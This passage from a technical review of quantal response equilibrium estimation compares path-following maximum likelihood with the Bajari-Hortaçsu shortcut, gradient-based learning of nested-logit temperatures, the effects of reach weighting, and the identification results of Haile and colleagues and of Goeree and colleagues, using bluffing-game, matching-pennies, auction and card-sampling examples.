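Let n(h, a) be the number of times players chose action a at information set h. The log-likelihood of an equilibrium p is Σ n(h, a) log p(a | h). With a common precision, the candidate equilibria lie on curves, so the search is one-dimensional. Bland and Turocy express the condition for a maximum in terms of the distance s along a curve:

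Σ n(h, a) · d log p(a | h)/ds = 0.

A path-following solver already computes these derivatives because they form the tangent, so checking when the sum changes sign takes almost no extra computation. One branch can have several peaks, so the solver has to keep going after the first. It must also check the Nash equilibrium at the end of the branch, since the best estimate of precision is sometimes infinite.

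The best-fitting equilibrium may also lie on a branch that does not start at uniform play. Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, handles this case by drawing random samples of strategies and parameters. The sampler favours points that fit the data and come close to satisfying the equilibrium equations, so it does not require a known starting point on each branch. It can still get stuck. In an example with two branches and invented data, three of four runs put the precision near 0.43, but the fourth started near the wrong branch and gave 3.17, with a far worse fit. Using a sampler that shares information between runs fixed the problem. Bland recommends path-following wherever it works well, because it is faster and more precise.

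### A shortcut that leaves out the equilibrium

In 2005, while studying auctions with many possible bids, Bajari and Hortaçsu proposed a way to estimate the precision parameter without solving for equilibria. If the data come from a quantal response equilibrium, the observed frequencies of actions approximate the players' beliefs about how others will act. An analyst can therefore compute each action's expected payoff from those frequencies, treat the payoffs as fixed, and choose the precision whose logit responses best match the data.

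With the payoffs held fixed, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to precision is the total payoff from the observed choices minus the total payoff expected from the fitted choices. Bland and Turocy show that the two totals must therefore be equal at any positive estimate. If the total from the observed choices is lower than uniform play would have given against the same opponents, the estimate is zero.

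Suppose that player 1 gets 200 High and 200 Low cards in the bluffing game, and bets with 90% of the High cards and 40% of the Low ones. Player 2 calls 75% of the 260 bets. Fitting plan QRE with a common precision gives:

| | Precision | High bets | Low bets | Player 2 calls | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.750 | −345.8 |
| Best equilibrium | 1.9 | 0.925 | 0.516 | 0.644 | −358.8 |
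| Shortcut | 1.9 | 0.929 | 0.442 | 0.570 | −366.0 |

The first row shows the best fit any model could achieve. The two methods' precision estimates agree, but their predicted behaviour differs, and the shortcut's probabilities are not an equilibrium at any precision. If player 2 called only 57% of the time, bluffing would have a higher expected payoff than folding, so a logit player would bluff with a Low card more than half the time, not 44%.

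### Near-equilibrium play that looks random

The two methods can also give completely different estimates of precision. Bland and Turocy (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2026) show this with a matching-pennies experiment from Ochs (1995). The row player earns 4 if both players choose their first action and 1 if both choose their second. The column player earns 1 if the choices differ. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses the first action 50% of the time and the column player 20%.

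The table shows how often each player chose the first action, with the row player's frequency before the column player's. Precision is in the rescaled payoff units that McKelvey and Palfrey used when they first fitted these data.

| Periods | Observed | Best equilibrium | Its precision | Shortcut | Its precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.615, 0.383 | 1.86 | 0.557, 0.485 | 1.01 |
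| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.57 | 0.601, 0.439 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.31 | 0.617, 0.306 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | infinite | 0.500, 0.500 | 0 |

The June 2024 draft prints 0.383 for the column player in the third block, but the payoffs and the precision of 3.34 imply 0.306.

In the last four periods, the best-fitting equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, while the shortcut's estimate is random choice by both players. At the observed frequencies, the row player's first action earned 1.14 on average and the second 0.72, in the original units. The column player's first action earned 0.55 and the second 0.46. Both players chose the better action less than half the time, which no positive precision can produce when payoffs are fixed. But these payoff differences exist only because the frequencies are slightly off the Nash equilibrium,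 where both players would be indifferent.

In this game the shortcut gives zero whenever the row player chooses the first action less than half the time, whatever the column player does. If both players followed the Nash equilibrium exactly, this would happen in about half of all samples of any size, so more data would not solve the problem. If the true precision is finite, the row player chooses the first action more than half the time in equilibrium, and the shortcut approaches the right answer as the sample grows.

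Bland and Turocy also measured the error in simulated first-price auctions with two bidders, six possible values for the object and bids from 0 to 6. They compared two sets of values, one slightly higher than the other. When the true precision was 16, the median estimate over equilibria was 16.1 with low values and 16.2 with high values. The shortcut gave 12.9 and 15.0. An experimenter using the shortcut could mistake this difference in estimation error for an effect of the stakes on how carefully people bid.

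The shortcut is faster, but it is rarely needed for two-player games because the payoff derivatives in their Jacobian are constants. Tracing an auction with two bidders, 50 values and 100 possible bids took about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer. In *Application*, Bland abandons the shortcut he used in a 2019 paper because it can fit the data to a curve very different from the equilibrium one.

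### Learning temperatures by gradient descent

With a separate temperature at each information set, the equilibria no longer lie on a curve that a solver can trace from end to end. Ling and colleagues instead treat the equilibrium solver as one layer of a neural network and improve the temperatures step by step:

1. Choose starting temperatures, or a function that computes them from features such as a player's age.
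2. Solve for the nested-logit QRE.
3. Compute the log loss, which is minus the average log-probability of the observed actions.
4. Find the derivative of the loss with respect to every τ_h, using the single adjoint solve described earlier.
5. Change the temperatures slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and return to step 2.

Temperatures must stay positive. One can ensure this by learning their logarithms.

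The method was tested on one-card poker, using 2,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples simulated from the model itself. A player's temperature depended on the betting so far but not on the card. Each of the two players can face two betting situations, so there were four parameters to learn, regardless of deck size. Each temperature was 0.001 plus the product of a weight between 0 and 0.01 and an observed feature between 0 and 1.

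After about 30 passes through the training data, the log loss was close to that of the true parameters. Each sample needed its own equilibrium because the feature differed between samples, so training required about 60,000 equilibria in total. Newton's method took almost a hundred times as long as the first-order solver to learn a model of similar quality, and a single pass with it took as long as the first-order solver's whole training run.

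This is good evidence that the computation works and that the method can recover a few shared temperatures when the model is correct, but no people took part, so it provides no evidence about how people play poker. Reach weighting also makes the temperatures look lower than they are in practice. In a 100-card deck, a τ_h of 0.01 means a temperature of at least 1 once the player has seen the card.

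### Deciding when to stop looking at cards

The test with human data used a one-player game from a 2016 study by Hunt and colleagues. Four cards, each with a value from 1 to 10, lie in two rows, and the player must guess which row has the larger sum. A correct guess earns 60 points and a wrong one loses 50. At each of the first three stages, the player can guess either row or spend points to reveal another card. At the fourth stage, all the cards are visible and the player must guess.

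Ling and colleagues fitted one temperature per stage. They also fitted a version in which a neural network set the four temperatures from the player's age and education. The log losses were:

| Model | Whole game | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.833 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.693 |
| Four temperatures | 1.422 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 0.826 | 0.130 |
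| With age and education | 1.419 | 0.874 | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.145 |

Random choice has a loss of log 3 when there are three options and log 2 when there are two. Four temperatures reduce the loss for the whole game by 0.411, and adding age and education reduces it by only another 0.003. The larger model is slightly worse at the second and fourth stages. Ling and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the final stage, making predictions so confident that a rare error greatly increased the loss. If the whole-game figure is the average total loss per game, the table implies that only about 6% of games reached that stage.

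The fitted temperatures were lower for better-educated players and for those in their mid-twenties and thirties. This agrees with the original study, in which more educated and middle-aged players earned the most. But these features barely improved prediction, so they are weak evidence for such differences, and the original study's scores are better evidence.

The results also lack a comparison with a model that uses a single temperature for all four stages. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. Without the single-temperature model, readers cannot tell from the table whether separate temperatures improve the fit.

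### Why the fitted temperatures fall tenfold

The fitted temperatures fell by a factor of about ten from each stage to the next. Ling and colleagues point out that a fall of this size is to be expected, because each revealed card leads to ten possible states. The fall therefore need not mean that people became far more rational as they saw more cards, although Ling and colleagues do attribute the falling log losses to growing rationality.

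Reach weighting alone produces this pattern. If the ten values are equally likely, τ_h falls tenfold per stage even for a player who is equally careful at every stage.

The word "about" matters here, because small differences in the ratio accumulate:

| Fall in τ_h per stage | Effective temperature at stage 4, relative to stage 1 |
|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.95 |
| 10 times | 1 |
| 12 times | 0.58 |

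An approximate factor of ten is therefore compatible with people becoming half as careful, equally careful or nearly twice as careful.

The falling log losses also do not show whether care changes. At the last stage, the correct guess earns 110 points more than the wrong one, and the player can see which guess is correct. The options at earlier stages often have much closer expected payoffs. Choices with a large payoff gap are easier to predict at any fixed temperature, so the loss can fall even if care does not change.

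### What one game cannot identify

Doubling all the payoffs and all the temperatures leaves every prediction the same, so a researcher who wants to estimate both must fix the scale of one, for example by using known money prizes or by setting one temperature to 1.

Known payoffs do not guarantee a useful test. At an information set with two actions, the temperature that fits the data exactly is

τ_h = (reach-weighted payoff difference) / (log-odds of the observed choice).

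The fitted temperature is positive whenever people choose the better-paying action more than half the time. Adjusting the temperature can therefore reproduce any frequency of that choice above one half, but none below it.

In the invented bluffing data, temperatures of 0.63 for High, 0.31 for Low and 0.14 for player 2 fit the three observed frequencies exactly. They raise the log-likelihood from −358.8 to −345.8, enough for a standard likelihood-ratio test to firmly reject a common temperature even after allowing for the two extra parameters. But the exact fit is not evidence for the new model, because it has as many parameters as there are frequencies to match.

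Even with separate temperatures, the model rules out most behaviour. High must bet more than half the time. Low must bet more than half the time if player 2 calls less than two-thirds of the time, and less than half if player 2 calls more often. Player 2 must call more than half the time when 3p_L is greater than p_H, and less than half when 3p_L is smaller. Only one-twelfth of all possible combinations of the three probabilities meet these conditions, and separate temperatures can fit all of them. A common temperature can fit only those on a single curve, where High always bets more often than Low, a restriction that separate temperatures do not impose.

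Goeree and colleagues found the same flexibility in a matching-pennies game where one of the row player's prizes is 9 instead of 1. If we assume only that players choose better actions more often than worse ones, one-sixth of all outcomes are possible. Logit and probit models with a separate error rate for each player can both produce all of these outcomes, so the choice between them doesn't affect which outcomes the model can fit in this game.

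Information sets with three or more actions are more informative. One temperature then has to explain at least two independent frequencies. For actions a, b and c with three different payoffs, the logit rule requires

log(p(a)/p(b)) / log(p(b)/p(c)) = (Q(a) − Q(b)) / (Q(b) − Q(c)),

which does not contain the temperature. Sharing a temperature across information sets also creates restrictions. The card-sampling model uses four temperatures for thousands of possible card combinations, so data could easily contradict it, but a table of average losses does not show whether they did.

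### When the noise can take any form

All these restrictions rely on the logit rule or at least on better actions being more likely. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved the result behind the earlier objection, that without these restrictions quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour that gives every action positive probability. This is true even if the disturbances must average zero and be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action but may be correlated.

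The example near the start used independent disturbances with different distributions. Correlated disturbances can give a more surprising result, even when their distributions are identical. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 2. The better option's disturbance is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 20. The worse option's disturbance is the same number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 20. Both disturbances are then uniform between 0 and 20, and subtracting 10 from each would make them average zero, but the worse option has the higher total 90% of the time.

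Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in a single game is uninformative without strong assumptions about the noise. They do not claim that the usual logit model is unfalsifiable. With a common precision, it confines behaviour to one or more curves, which can be a severe restriction, depending on the game. In one three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted, the row player almost never chooses one of the actions in any logit equilibrium above a certain precision. These equilibria allow almost any split of the remaining probability between the other two actions that favours the Nash action. A good fit there shows little more than that people avoid a bad action and prefer a better one. Haile and colleagues therefore suggest simulating the full range of outcomes that a model allows before treating a good fit as a success.

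### Regular quantal response equilibrium

Goeree and colleagues responded to an earlier draft of that paper by restricting the choice rule directly. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, it must satisfy four axioms:

- **Interiority:** every action has positive probability.
- **Continuity:** choice probabilities are continuous and differentiable functions of expected payoffs.
- **Responsiveness:** raising one action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, makes that action more likely.
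- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

Monotonicity rules out the constructions above. It holds if the disturbances are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as with independent and identically distributed noise.

Plausible noise can, however, make a player choose a worse option more often than a better one. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the first has a normal disturbance with variance 10 while the others have almost none. The player chooses the first option about 26% of the time and the second almost never. Goeree and colleagues, who devised this example, put the first figure at about one half, but with either figure the player chooses the worst option more often than the middle one. They knew of no systematic evidence that people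 behave this way.

Nested-logit QRE only partly fits this framework. It satisfies monotonicity at each information set if payoffs are measured by their soft values. But it can violate monotonicity over whole plans, because nested logit is designed to treat similar options differently from dissimilar ones. In the bus example, with a temperature ratio of one half, the traveller takes the car 41% of the time and each bus 29%, although all three are worth the same.

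The axioms also make predictions across games. In the matching-pennies game, raising the row player's prize for one outcome must make the row player choose the corresponding action more often. Nash equilibrium predicts no change, and Goeree and colleagues cite several experiments that found the increase. But Haile and colleagues point out that the axioms predict this increase only if the choice rule stays the same when the payoffs change. If the noise may change with every game, each game must again be fitted separately.

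### Making separate temperatures testable

The assumption that noise does not change with payoffs, which Haile and colleagues call invariance, lets one compare games without assuming logit. One uses the opponents' observed play to calculate each action's expected payoff in both games, then subtracts the average over the player's actions to get its relative payoff. One then ranks the actions by how much their relative payoffs rose from the first game to the second. For every k, the combined probability of the top k actions must be at least as high in the second game as in the first. With two actions, the one whose relative payoff rose must not become less common.

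The natural way to test separate temperatures is to fit them in one version of a game and use them to predict play in another. Suppose the cost of folding in the bluffing game rises from 1 to 2. With no further adjustment, the three temperatures fitted to the invented data predict that High bets 96% of the time, Low bets 57% and player 2 calls 94%. Each of the three frequencies observed in the new version would therefore test one of these predictions.

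The same exercise could also compare definitions. Agent QRE fits the original data perfectly with temperatures on arrival of 1.25, 0.62 and 0.21. If these stay fixed when the cost of folding rises, it predicts that Low bets 59% of the time and player 2 calls 92% of the time. The two models' predictions are so close that telling them apart would take roughly a thousand hands. A larger change in how often play reaches an information set would distinguish them in fewer hands.

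Invariance is a strong assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. The centipede estimates changed with the stakes, and Haile and colleagues cite an auction study that formally rejected a fixed noise distribution. A failed prediction could therefore mean that the equilibrium model is wrong or that people became more careful. Changing only the opponent's payoffs helps, because a player's noise has less reason to change when their own payoffs stay the same. In the example above, player 2 faces the same payoffs after a bet whatever folding costs, so player 2's calling rate gives the cleaner test.

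In the card-sampling game, one could reduce the number of possible card values from ten to five and keep the prizes the same. If people are equally careful at every stage, the fitted τ_h should fall about fivefold per stage. If the tenfold fall reflects a real change in how people think as the game goes on, τ_h should still fall close to tenfold per stage.
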